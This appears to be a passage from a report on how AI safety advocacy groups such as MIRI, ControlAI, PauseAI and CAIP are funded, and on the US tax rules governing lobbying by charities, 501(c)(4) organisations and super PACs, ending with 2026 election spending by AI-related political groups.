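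The match was slightly less generous than it sounded, because about $215,000 of it was the early grant that MIRI would have kept anyway. Donors whose gifts took the total from about $1.4 million to $1.6 million may have believed they were bringing in matching money that in fact already belonged to MIRI.

MIRI had received $515,000 in donations before Christmas Day. Another $1.29 million arrived in the last week of the year, including $582,000 on New Year's Eve. A group that needed the money for January's salaries would have had to plan redundancies before most of it arrived.

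MIRI had 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of the money, and 195 new ones. About 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more. MIRI suspects that falling cryptocurrency prices reduced its total, because people who made money from cryptocurrency have given it generous donations in good years.

MIRI missed its fundraising target and expected to spend much of 2026 raising more money. But in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. The first gift suggests that a public target can be useful even when a group misses it, because a rich donor can see exactly how much is still needed.

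| Source | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| About 350 donors to the fundraiser | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | 10% |

These gifts total about $16.3 million, and MIRI reports that they roughly tripled its reserves, so it must have had about $8 million beforehand. It would also have had about that much if it had started 2025 with $16 million and spent a little under $8 million. MIRI therefore probably began its fundraiser with about a year of funding left, which was half of what it likes to hold but far more than CAIP or any of the PauseAI groups had when they asked for help.

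MIRI can now hire with more confidence. Its income is still concentrated, since Moskovitz alone gave more than five times as much as the 350 people in the fundraiser combined, but it has already received his money. If he never gives again, MIRI should still have around three years at its old rate of spending to replace his funding.

### ControlAI's growth and its undisclosed income

ControlAI has grown quickly but has not published how much it raises. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that it had between 9 and 15 full-time employees over 2025 and early 2026. About three of them worked on the UK Parliament. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, reported in March 2026 that its work in Canada and Germany had expanded from about 50 lawmakers to more than 100 in two months.

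CAIP needed about $160,000 a year per employee, so a rough guess is that 15 people would cost ControlAI $2.4 million a year, before any advertising. ControlAI's payroll was probably smaller, because Miotti and colleagues describe its staff as "remarkably junior". The $50 million a year they want would therefore be many times what ControlAI spent on staff in 2025.

Journalists have named only one funder, Jaan Tallinn. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026), a hostile newsletter article that its author has since corrected, quotes reports from The Guardian and Wired that he supports the group. Neither report gives an amount. The British company's accounts contain no income or spending figures, and American 501(c)(4) groups don't have to name their donors publicly.

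The gift from Secure Future Research in the German Bundestag's lobby register was very likely a transfer from one part of ControlAI to another. According to the newsletter article, which cites the British company register, Secure Future Research Ltd is the legal name of ControlAI's British company. ControlAI's entry in the lobby register uses its American address. The register entry doesn't show who originally supplied the money.

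ControlAI doesn't accept small donations, although it had about 180,000 email subscribers by spring 2026. One possible reason is that small donations would raise little relative to its costs. If 1% of those subscribers gave $100 a year, ControlAI would collect $180,000, about half the salary it proposes for one principal employee. The same amount would cover all of PauseAI UK's costs for more than a year.

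A group that relies on a few large gifts can grow quickly, because one conversation with a donor may raise enough to hire several people. It is also more exposed if a donor stops giving. Tallinn may supply most of ControlAI's income. If he stopped, ControlAI would have no base of regular donors to ask for help and couldn't offer new donors a tax deduction. It hasn't announced a shortfall, and outsiders can't estimate how long it would survive one because they don't have its accounts.

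### Notice, concentration and the effect on staff

The table compares the six groups. The time left is counted from each group's public appeal, and the figure for MIRI is an estimate from its reserves.

| Group | Largest known source | Time left | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | FLI, about 59% of donations up to the end of 2025 | About 4 months | Unclear |
| PauseAI US | One individual, perhaps 31% of 2024 income | Under 2 months | Survived and later received $200,000 from FLI |
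| PauseAI UK | PauseAI, all costs until mid-2026 | About 3 months | Sought small gifts and accepted anonymity for donors |
| CAIP | Unknown, but several donors gave six figures | Under a month | Closed |
| MIRI | Moskovitz, 61% of the money raised from December 2025 to early 2026 | About a year | Roughly tripled its reserves |
| ControlAI | Tallinn, amount undisclosed | Unknown | Sought $50 million a year |

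Every group whose figures are good enough to check got most of its income from a few sources, yet the groups fared very differently. How long a group could keep running without new money mattered more than how concentrated its income was. MIRI could have waited five months for a Survival and Flourishing Fund decision, been rejected and still had months to look elsewhere, while CAIP and the PauseAI groups could not have.

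The same few people also fund several of these groups. Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn has helped pay for early grants to PauseAI US, support for CAIP and MIRI's match. He also backs ControlAI. He is unusually supportive of advocacy, but if he changed his mind or his wealth fell sharply, several groups could face a funding crisis at once.

CAIP and ControlAI are the closest comparison. Both started in 2023, employed ten or more people at their peak and explained AI risk to legislators in private meetings. Tallinn had supported both, so his backing alone can't explain why CAIP closed and ControlAI grew.

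One possible reason is that ControlAI's results are easier to show to a donor. lgonza reports that its public statement had 125 signatures from British lawmakers by May 2026. CAIP's best results included changes to three draft bills, but it couldn't name the offices that had accepted them, and none of the bills passed. A busy funder can look at a signature count, although the count doesn't prove that ControlAI did more good.

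A shortage of money also harms groups differently depending on how they work. PauseAI UK could cut its spending and rely on volunteers. CAIP was built around experienced lobbyists in an expensive city, and once they started looking for other jobs, little of the organisation was left to save. PauseAI has been moving from relying on volunteers towards relying on paid staff, which makes reserves more important than they used to be. If it followed MIRI's rule of holding two years' spending, it would need $600,000 in reserve even on its survival budget, about as much as it says it has had to work with since 2023.

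## How much may a 501(c)(3) charity lobby, and what may its funders pay for?

The law limits how much a 501(c)(3) charity can spend on lobbying, which matters to AI safety groups because many of them want new laws or a treaty. The limits are looser than they sound, because "lobbying" has a much narrower meaning in tax law than in ordinary speech.

A charity's lobbying is subject to one of two tests. The default test is vague, but a charity can opt in to the other, which sets fixed dollar limits.

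### The default test

Unless a charity opts out of the default rule, "no substantial part" of its activities can be attempts to influence legislation. "Substantial" has no official definition, and the IRS, the US tax authority, decides case by case, looking mainly at how much money and time, including volunteers' time, the charity puts into lobbying.

The closest thing to a numerical limit on lobbying under the insubstantial part test is 5% of an organisation's "time and effort". Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Under the Insubstantial Part Test* (2021), a guide for charities, attributes this figure to a federal court decision from the 1950s. Some charities treat anything below 5% as safe, but the IRS has never adopted the figure.

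A charity that lobbies too much in a single year may lose its tax exemption, which makes all its income taxable. It then also owes a tax of 5% of what it spent on lobbying that year. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing the charity would probably lose its exemption, can jointly owe another 5%. On $100,000 of lobbying, each of these taxes would be only $5,000. Losing the exemption would do far more harm, because donors could no longer deduct their gifts and foundations would find it harder to make grants.

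Because the penalty is so large and the limit is unclear, a careful director will keep lobbying well below where the limit might be. Volunteer networks have an extra reason to worry, because a group with three employees and several hundred people phoning Congress might spend very little on lobbying and still devote a large share of its total time to it.

### The 501(h) election and its limits

Congress created the alternative in 1976 because of concerns about the default test, according to a Treasury explanation republished by Tax Notes, a tax news service. A charity opts in by filing a one-page form to make a choice called the "501(h) election", according to the law firm paper by Political Law Briefing (2026). The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* says a charity can file at any time during the tax year it wants to cover, and the election lasts until the charity revokes it. Churches and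 private foundations can't opt in.

The limit depends on a charity's exempt-purpose spending. This is roughly everything it spends on its charitable work, including administration and the lobbying itself, but not the cost of a separate fundraising unit or outside fundraisers. Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*, a charity may spend the following on lobbying without paying tax:

- 20% of the first $500,000 of exempt-purpose spending
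- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, up to an overall maximum of $1 million

Grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about specific legislation, may take up no more than a quarter of the total.

For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the four steps give $100,000, $75,000, $50,000 and $25,000, for a total of $250,000. The table shows the limits for several budgets.

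| Yearly exempt-purpose spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending | Of which grassroots, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $40,000 | 20% | $10,000 |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% | $62,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |

The grassroots allowance is part of the total lobbying allowance. A charity that spends $500,000 could spend its whole $100,000 allowance on direct lobbying, or $75,000 on direct lobbying and $25,000 on grassroots lobbying.

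The formula favours small charities. MIRI was spending a little under $8 million a year before its recent gifts, and at that size the limit would be about $550,000, or 7% of its spending. Congress has never raised the dollar amounts it set in 1976, so inflation has made them steadily tighter.

A very large charity might therefore prefer to stay with the default test. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025. If 5% is safe under the default test, FLI could have spent about $2.3 million on lobbying, more than twice the $1 million maximum under the election. But it would have been relying on an old court decision about time and effort, with no promise from the IRS. A group spending $500,000 could spend $100,000 on lobbying under the election, compared with $25,000 at 5%.

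A charity can't increase its lobbying allowance by splitting itself up. Four unconnected charities that each spend $500,000 could spend a total of $400,000 on lobbying, while a single charity that spends $2 million could spend only $250,000. But the Code treats two charities as one organisation if one's governing document binds it to follow the other's decisions on legislation, or if people from one hold enough votes on the other's board to decide its position on legislation. Sharing one director, as PauseAI US and The Midas Project did in 2024, wouldn't normally be enough to link two charities in this way.

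### What happens to a charity that overspends

A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. If it exceeds both, it pays the tax only on the larger excess.

Suppose a group with a $500,000 budget spends $60,000 on emails and leaflets urging the public to call Congress about a bill, and does no other lobbying. It is within its overall limit of $100,000 but $35,000 over its grassroots limit, so it owes $8,750 in tax. Some groups might accept that cost for an important bill.

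If the group did this every year, it would lose its exemption. A charity loses its 501(c)(3) status if its lobbying spending over four years exceeds 150% of its combined limits for those years, and the same test applies separately to grassroots lobbying. The group in the example could spend an average of up to $37,500 a year on grassroots lobbying without exceeding the grassroots threshold.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying or grass roots expenditures normally in excess of ceiling amount* includes an invented charity, W, that makes this mistake. Over four years, W spends $470,000 on lobbying, which is below its combined limits of $580,000. But $220,000 of that is grassroots lobbying, $2,500 more than W's grassroots ceiling of $217,500. W loses its exemption as a result, after paying $19,375 in tax on its grassroots spending. To get the exemption back, it has to apply again and show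 that it won't knowingly break the rules.

New charities have less room for error than older ones, because the four-year averaging period excludes any years before they became charities. A group in its second year has only two years to average, so if it spends heavily on lobbying for one bill that year, it has at most one year of lower spending to offset it.

Even so, the election is much more lenient than the default test. A group that exceeds its lobbying limit in one year usually owes a tax but keeps its exemption, and the 5% tax on managers doesn't apply. A small group that intends to lobby regularly seems to have no good reason not to file the form.

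### What counts as lobbying

The election also gives a charity precise definitions of lobbying. The Treasury regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, available online in the government's eCFR, sets them out with dozens of invented examples.

Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator or legislative employee that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Such a communication with another government official also counts if the official may help write the legislation and the main purpose is to influence it. "Specific legislation" includes any definite proposal that the charity supports or opposes, even if nobody has introduced it as a bill, so a charity that gives a legislator its own model bill and argues for it is lobbying.

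Grassroots lobbying is a communication with the public that refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act. A charity encourages action if it does any of these things:

- tells people to contact a legislator or an official who is helping to write the legislation
- gives a legislator's address, phone number or similar details
- supplies a petition, postcard or something similar to send
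- names a legislator who will vote on the bill as opposed, undecided, the reader's own representative or a member of the relevant committee

All the elements have to be present. An article that praises a bill and recommends that it pass isn't lobbying if it doesn't tell readers what to do.

The table applies these rules to things AI safety groups commonly do, assuming the group is a charity that has made the election.

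| Activity | Is it lobbying? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A protest for an international AI treaty | No, if the US hasn't begun to negotiate one | Negotiations begin and organisers urge people to contact senators |
| An email asking the public to call Congress about a named bill | Yes, grassroots | It goes only to the group's members, which makes it direct lobbying |
| A briefing for an agency that is writing safety rules | No | The main purpose is to influence a bill that the agency is helping to write |
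| An analysis that gives both sides of a bill | No, even if it reaches a conclusion | It tells readers to contact legislators |
| Testimony that a committee requested in writing | No | The group offers the testimony itself, or only one senator asked for it |
| A volunteer's unpaid visit to a legislator about a bill | Yes, but it uses none of the limit | The group pays for the volunteer's travel or training |

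A treaty that needs the Senate's approval becomes "legislation" when the President's representative begins to negotiate it with other countries. Until then, a group can demand an AI treaty in protests and slogans without lobbying. A resolution in Congress calling for a treaty would count as legislation even before negotiations began.

General slogans usually don't count as lobbying either. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity gives people a coupon to send to their legislators with the words "I support a drug-free America". This isn't lobbying, because people don't widely associate the phrase with any particular bill. In another, a pamphlet tells people to ask Congress to pass the "President's plan for a drug-free America", which is lobbying because the phrase has become a common name for a real proposal. "Pause AI" on a postcard to Congress looks more like the coupon, but if a bill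 became widely known by that name, the same postcard could become grassroots lobbying.

**Emails to supporters.** Asking members to contact legislators counts as direct lobbying, and asking them to get other people to do so counts as grassroots lobbying. Telling members about a bill without asking them to act generally isn't lobbying. These rules help a small group, because its grassroots allowance is only a quarter of its total lobbying allowance. But the regulation distinguishes members from people who merely subscribe to a newsletter, so a group with a mailing list and no membership scheme can't assume that its subscribers count as members.

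The lobbying limits cover legislatures, not executive agencies, so a charity may spend as much as it wants trying to shape regulations. In one example, a state passes a law on day care, and a week later a charity sends the responsible agency a detailed set of proposed rules, which doesn't count as lobbying. Likewise, if Congress passed a law requiring AI companies to test their models, a charity could argue over every detail of the tests with the agency in charge.

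A research report can support or oppose a bill without counting as lobbying. It has to present the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions, and the charity can't send it only to people on one side. The charity may name undecided senators in the report, provided it doesn't tell readers to contact them or give readers the means to do so. A "fact sheet" that leaves out contrary evidence doesn't qualify.

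A charity can lose this protection later by reusing a report in a campaign. If it prepares a report mainly for lobbying, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact Congress, the cost of the research counts as grassroots spending. The charity can avoid this by first distributing the report widely without the request, such as to universities and newspapers. Costs the charity paid more than six months before the mailing don't count either.

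The regulation treats standards similarly. It describes a charity that writes a safety code for electrical wiring, which professionals use widely and some states later adopt as law. Writing and printing the code isn't lobbying, because its main purpose was safety. Only the cost of persuading state legislators to adopt it counts as lobbying. A charity that wrote a testing standard for AI companies would have a good case for the same treatment if companies used the standard.

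A charity can give a committee its opinion of a bill without lobbying if the committee asks for that opinion. The invitation to testify must be in writing and come from the committee or another official body, in its own name, and the charity must make its answer available to every member. A phone call from a senator's office or a letter signed only by the senator isn't enough. If the charity asks to testify and then opposes the bill, that is direct lobbying. Press coverage of the hearing doesn't turn the testimony into grassroots lobbying.

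**Volunteers.** The election limits only spending, so unpaid time doesn't count. In one of the regulations' examples, a charity that has already used its full grassroots allowance owes nothing extra when numerous unpaid volunteers also do substantial lobbying on its behalf. Under the default test, the IRS would consider the volunteers' time. This difference is probably the best reason for a protest network to make the election. The network should still track related costs, because money spent on recruiting and training volunteers to collect signatures for a bill, or on printing the petitions, counts as grassroots spending.

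Private briefings about AI risk in general do not count as lobbying either, even when the listener is a member of Congress considering an AI bill. The charity has to avoid discussing the merits of a particular proposal, which may be difficult once the legislator asks what should be done.

Some activities count as lobbying even though they may not sound like it. A group would be lobbying if it asked the public to write to senators about a cabinet nominee whose views on AI it disliked, because the Senate votes on the nomination. Asking people to urge the President to support a bill also counts.

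### Adverts that can kill a bill without being lobbying

A charity can spend a lot on adverts about a bill without the money counting towards its lobbying limit. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity runs three weeks of adverts against a gun control bill. The charity calls the bill outrageous and warns viewers that they will become criminals if it passes. Public pressure forces the bill's withdrawal before any vote. None of the adverts counts as lobbying, because they don't tell anyone to contact a legislator.

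A special rule covers adverts in the two weeks before a legislature or committee votes on a highly publicised bill. A paid advert that takes a view on the bill's subject is presumed to be grassroots lobbying if it either mentions the bill or encourages people to contact legislators about the subject. The charity can rebut this by showing that it regularly runs such adverts or that the timing had nothing to do with the vote. This presumption did not apply to the gun adverts because the vote never happened.

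This rule applies to television, radio, billboards and general newspapers and magazines. The definition doesn't mention online video or social media, where AI safety groups do much of their advertising. Building a campaign on that omission without a lawyer's advice would be risky, but much advertising still falls outside the ordinary definition of grassroots lobbying. A charity could pay for adverts explaining why superintelligence is dangerous without coming near its lobbying limit.

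An advert loses this freedom if it identifies an opposing senator who will vote on the bill. Under the regulation, "the junior Senator from State Z" counts as identification, but a complaint that "most of the Senators from the Farm Belt states" support a bad bill does not. These distinctions let a charity know in advance what it can print, though campaigners may find them silly.

### The ban on election campaigning

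Since 1954, a law known as the Johnson Amendment has barred 501(c)(3) organisations from supporting or opposing candidates, as researchers who study charities explain in The Conversation. The ban applies however little a charity spends. A charity risks its tax exemption if it endorses a candidate, campaigns against one or gives one money.

An AI safety charity may engage in grassroots lobbying by telling voters that a senator is undecided on a bill and asking them to call the senator, but it may not tell them to vote the senator out. It may also do non-partisan election work, such as registering voters and hosting forums where candidates answer questions, including a forum on AI.

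Ballot measures fall under the lobbying rules because voters are deciding on a law, not choosing a candidate. Voters are in effect the legislature, so "Vote no on Proposition X" counts as direct lobbying. A charity can therefore spend its whole lobbying allowance on such a campaign, not just the quarter allowed for grassroots lobbying.

Groups that want to back candidates need a different kind of organisation, such as a 501(c)(4) or a political committee.

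### What private foundations may pay for

Private foundations, such as Good Ventures, owe tax on any money they spend on lobbying and have no allowance like the one under the 501(h) election. They can still give to charities that lobby if they structure the grant properly.

The main condition is that the foundation doesn't earmark the money for lobbying, meaning that it has no agreement, written or spoken, that the charity will use the grant to lobby. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a foundation can make a general support grant to a public charity that has told the foundation about its lobbying. The foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the whole grant on lobbying, though the charity must still stay within its own lobbying limit.

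When a foundation funds a specific project, its grants to that project in a given year can't exceed the non-lobbying part of the project's budget for that year.

Suppose a charity plans a $200,000 project on AI testing, including $20,000 to lobby for a testing bill. A foundation may give up to $180,000. If it gives the full $200,000, it owes tax on the extra $20,000. The amounts come from an example in the regulation, but the AI project is hypothetical.

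However, two foundations can pay for the entire project by giving $100,000 each, because each compares only its own grant with the $180,000 of other work. The IRS (2004) confirmed in an information letter that a foundation need not consider where the rest of a project's money comes from, even if the charity is asking only other foundations. The letter is general guidance, not a binding ruling, but it means foundations can together cover a project's full cost, including lobbying, without any of them having legally paid for lobbying.

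The foundation can rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt it. In another of the regulation's examples, a charity budgets $50,000 of a $100,000 project for lobbying but spends $90,000 on it. The foundation owes no tax on its first payment of $40,000 because it had no reason to suspect the overspending. If the foundation then pays another $40,000 knowing what happened, and the charity overspends in the same way again, the foundation owes tax on $30,000 of the second payment. A group that underestimates its lobbying can therefore lose a funder's next instalment as well as face its own tax bill.

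Many grant agreements restrict lobbying more than the law requires. According to the IRS letter, a foundation giving to a public charity doesn't have to forbid it from lobbying with the grant. The agreement can instead state, if it's true, that nobody has agreed to use the money for lobbying. Advocacy groups should ask for this milder wording, because a charity that promises not to lobby with a grant has to find other money for its lobbyist.

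Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) warns that foundations can't use general support grants for a project inside a larger charity, including a fiscally sponsored one. They have to use the project grant rule, so a new group without its own charitable status needs a budget that separates lobbying from everything else. A sponsored project is also legally part of its sponsor, so its lobbying counts towards the sponsor's limit. A sponsor with dozens of projects may reasonably tell a protest group to lobby less than it would like.

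Unlike private foundations, public charities may earmark a grant for lobbying if they count the money towards their own lobbying limit. FLI isn't a private foundation, so it could in principle give a group $100,000 specifically to lobby for a bill. If FLI had made the 501(h) election, that grant would use a tenth of its allowance.

Anyone may contact government agencies. A private foundation can pay a charity to work on regulations, or talk to the officials itself, without owing tax. It can also pay for public discussion of AI's dangers and for balanced research on a bill. A foundation that says the law prevents it from funding policy work is therefore usually being more cautious than the law requires, although checking each grant takes staff time.

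### How much charities lobby in practice

Most American charities say they have never lobbied. Faulk, Kim and MacIndoe (2023), in *The Retreat of Influence*, surveyed a nationally representative sample in 2022 and found that only 25% had ever done so, down from 74% in a similar survey in 2000. The share that knew a charity may support or oppose federal legislation fell from 54% to 32%.

Ignorance of the rules probably explains some of the fall, as the researchers believe, but perhaps not most of it. Of the charities that didn't engage in policy, 56% said it wasn't relevant to their mission. Charities in coalitions were also much more likely to advocate or lobby: 57% did, against 12% of the rest. Coalitions may teach their members the rules, or charities that already want to lobby may be more likely to join.

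The fall may be smaller than it looks. The same report's chapter on the past 30 years describes the percentage of charities that lobby as stable and lobbying expenses as growing. The team later concluded that charities had changed what they mean by "political advocacy", according to the summary in *New Report Reveals More Measured Approach to Political Advocacy Among Nonprofits* (Schar School, George Mason University, 2024). If directors no longer think of a phone call to a legislator as lobbying, a survey will show a decline even if they make as many calls as before.

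Penalties are extremely rare, according to the team's article in The Conversation. That should reassure a group that keeps decent records, but ignoring the limits is still risky, particularly for campaigners who have annoyed large companies and may attract complaints.

### What the limits mean for an AI safety group

Charities report their lobbying each year on Schedule C of their tax return, which is public, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains. AI safety groups tend to publicise their meetings and phone calls rather than the amount they spend on lobbying. Lucido Data, a website that summarises non-profit returns, lists PauseAI US's total income and spending for 2024. Those totals show how much the law would have allowed the group to spend on lobbying, but not how much it spent.

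PauseAI US spent $249,095 that year. With the election in force, it could have spent about $49,800 on lobbying, including at most $12,450 on grassroots lobbying. The group describes its work as half lobbying. Half its spending would be about $124,500, two and a half times the limit.

PauseAI US's fundraising page, *Donate to help pause AI*, uses "lobbying" to cover meetings with lawmakers, grassroots mobilisation and other policy work. Much of that may fall outside the legal definition, and volunteers do some of it unpaid, so this doesn't suggest that PauseAI US broke the law. A group that uses the word so broadly in public needs careful timesheets, because a regulator or a hostile journalist may take the description literally.

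The limit could still affect whom PauseAI US hires. The group planned to spend about $300,000 in 2025, which would allow roughly $60,000 of lobbying. Its three employees cost about $87,000 each on average. At that cost, a full-time lobbyist who spent around two-thirds of their paid time on lobbying, as the law defines it, would use up the allowance and leave nothing for emails asking the public to call Congress. The lobbyist could spend the remaining third on work with agencies, general briefings or training people to organise protests.

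A larger budget raises the lobbying limit, but by less than the added spending. If PauseAI US spent FLI's $200,000 grant on top of that $300,000 in a single year, its limit would rise by $40,000. The other $160,000 would have to pay for work other than lobbying.

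## Why do some groups add a 501(c)(4) or a political committee, and what does it cost them?

A charity that has reached its lobbying limit can't spend more on lobbying, however much money it has, but it can set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4) to lobby further. Campaigners who also want to help candidates win can add a super PAC.

These extra freedoms make money harder to raise. The last row of the table assumes a donor who pays tax at 35% and can deduct the full amount of a charitable gift.

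| | Charity | 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited | Not its purpose |
| Campaigning for candidates | Banned | Allowed, if it isn't the main activity | Unlimited, if independent of candidates |
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | No | No |
| Must name its donors publicly | No | No | Yes |
| Amount received when a gift costs the donor $6,500 | $10,000 | $6,500 | $6,500 |

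### Two organisations with one purpose

The Center for AI Safety is a charity, and its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does the lobbying. The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4), tried to add a partner charity, but the charity was still waiting for approval when the money ran short.

Sister organisations can share an office and employees, but they are legally separate, so each needs its own accounts and tax return. Steptoe, a law firm, advises them to record lobbying and political work separately and to keep their cost-sharing agreements up to date. Otherwise the charity may end up paying for campaigns that endanger its tax exemption.

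Suppose a charity and its sister organisation share a lobbyist who costs $87,000 a year, the average for an employee of PauseAI US, and who spends 60% of their time on the sister organisation's work. The sister organisation should pay $52,200 of that and a similar share of the rent. The lobbyist has to keep timesheets, because if the charity pays more than its share, the extra may count towards its lobbying limit. If the extra pays for election work, the charity has broken the law.

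The 501(c)(4) can give money freely to its affiliated charity, but the charity can fund the 501(c)(4) only within limits. The charity may pay for a specific charitable project, such as a public report. If a charity that has made the 501(h) election gives the 501(c)(4) an unrestricted grant, it generally has to count the money as its own lobbying, up to the amount the 501(c)(4) spends on lobbying. The 501(c)(4)'s grassroots lobbying counts first, and the charity's limit for grassroots lobbying is lower than its limit for lobbying overall. None of the charity's money may go to election work.

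Keeping a second set of accounts is a serious expense for a small group. If a charity and its sister organisation each spent about $19,000 a year on accounting, as PauseAI US did in 2024, the two bills would take nearly 13% of a $300,000 budget. A group of that size should probably use up the charity's lobbying allowance before it creates another entity.

### What a gift costs the donor

A donor who pays tax at 35% and gives a charity $10,000 saves $3,500 in tax if the whole gift is deductible, so the gift costs the donor $6,500. For the same cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) only $6,500, because that gift would not be deductible as a charitable contribution. The 501(c)(4) must therefore do about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar to match the charity.

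The American rules on deducting gifts to charity changed in 2026 under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax law passed in July 2025. People who itemise (list their deductions instead of taking a standard amount) can now deduct only the part of their total giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income. Those in the top tax band of 37% save at most 35 cents for each dollar they deduct. People who take the standard deduction used to get nothing for their gifts, but can now deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charities, or $2,000 for a married couple filing together, though gifts to donor-advised funds don't qualify.

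| Donor | Gift to charity | Tax saved | Real cost | What a 501(c)(4)'s dollar must do to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 35%, other gifts already exceed the 0.5% threshold | $10,000 | $3,500 | $6,500 | 1.54 times as much |
| Pays 35%, income of $400,000, no other gifts | $10,000 | $2,800 | $7,200 | 1.39 times |
| Pays 22%, single, takes the standard deduction | $1,000 | $220 | $780 | 1.28 times |
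| Pays 22%, single, takes the standard deduction | $10,000 | $220 | $9,780 | 1.02 times |

Rich donors lose the most tax savings when they give to a 501(c)(4) instead of a charity, and groups such as ControlAI rely on rich donors. At a 35% rate, a donor could save up to $35,000 in tax by giving $100,000 to a charity.

The comparison is different for a donor who wants to fund lobbying in particular. At a charity that spends less than $500,000 a year, an extra $10,000 raises the lobbying limit by only $2,000. If the charity has already reached its limit, a $10,000 gift that costs the donor $6,500 after tax funds only $2,000 of lobbying, while giving $6,500 to a 501(c)(4) funds $6,500 of it. But a charity with plenty of its allowance left could spend the whole $10,000 on lobbying, which is more than the 501(c)(4) could spend from the same donor.

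Donor-advised funds rarely help fund a 501(c)(4) or political committee, because federal law taxes the fund's sponsor on a grant to a non-charity unless the grant has a charitable purpose and the sponsor supervises the spending. Many sponsors prefer to avoid the paperwork.

Private foundations have the same duty to supervise, and making a general support grant to a 501(c)(4) doesn't protect them from the tax on lobbying. A foundation could pay a 501(c)(4) to write a balanced report on AI testing, but not to do the lobbying and election work that usually led the group to form a 501(c)(4).

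These groups therefore depend mostly on money that donors haven't yet given away. Someone who expects to support political work later would be unwise to put all the money they plan to give into a donor-advised fund now, even though they would get an immediate tax deduction.

### How much election work a 501(c)(4) may do

A 501(c)(4) may spend some of its money campaigning for or against candidates, but nobody knows exactly how much. The tax code requires it to operate "exclusively" for social welfare. Under Treasury regulations, this means "primarily", and campaigning doesn't count as social welfare. *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules* (Tuck, Dickerson and Reid, 2025) puts the informal ceiling at 40% of a year's spending. Steptoe reports that the IRS once indicated 50%, while others suggest 30% or 40%. For a group that spends $10 million a year, the ceiling could be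 from $3 million to $5 million.

Two court decisions have made it less certain how much political work a 501(c)(4) can do. In one, a federal court in Washington ruled in September 2025 in favour of Freedom Path, a group the IRS had denied 501(c)(4) status for doing too much political work. The IRS had weighed all the facts and circumstances instead of applying a fixed rule, and the court held that this test was unconstitutionally vague as applied to Freedom Path. The decision covers only that group, but others can now make the same argument. The IRS can't easily replace the test, because a long-standing condition in its budget forbids it to issue or revise guidance on the subject.

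The other decision points towards stricter limits. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, denied 501(c)(4) status to Memorial Hermann, a healthcare organisation that mainly benefited providers and insurers. The court relied on a 1945 Supreme Court case under which one substantial non-exempt purpose is enough to lose an exemption.

The reasoning in Memorial Hermann's case, which did not involve elections, could also apply to campaign spending. A group that spends 20% of its budget on campaigns is below the informal 40% ceiling, but a court that followed the Fifth Circuit could still decide that 20% is substantial. The IRS may therefore struggle to defend its test in one court while another court lets it enforce a stricter test.

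Politics adds to the risk. Steptoe tells tax-exempt groups to prepare for more audits, citing a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration wanted its allies in the IRS's criminal division to pursue left-leaning groups. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Trump's allies have since opened a campaign against Anthropic and safety advocates connected with effective altruism. An AI safety 501(c)(4) with careless records could be an easy target.

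### Who spent money on the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light federal regulation to override state AI laws, did much to draw safety donors into elections. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving because he feared such a rich opponent would frighten politicians into silence.

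Public First is the main network on the other side. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded it. Its central organisation is a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, which is linked to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans) and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Leading the Future also has a separate committee for each party. This lets a network appeal to partisan voters in both parties. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online ad campaigns. One advert praised a Utah Democrat for having fought "MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

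Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million and said that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. If Public First Action's figure is right, Anthropic had by then supplied at most about 40% of the group's money. The group would therefore be independent in the sense that most of its money doesn't come from companies, unless its undisclosed donors include other AI companies.

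Two smaller groups joined later. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance with support from tech workers, and it campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety. Its super PAC and 501(c)(4) had together raised $11.7 million by mid-October. Tomorrow Together backs candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres, and it announced $4 million of spending in October.

By then, Curi reported, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. Later counts differ because they measure different things:

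| Count | Safety side | Industry side | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curi, 14 October | $48 million | Not counted | Not counted | Groups and individual donors |
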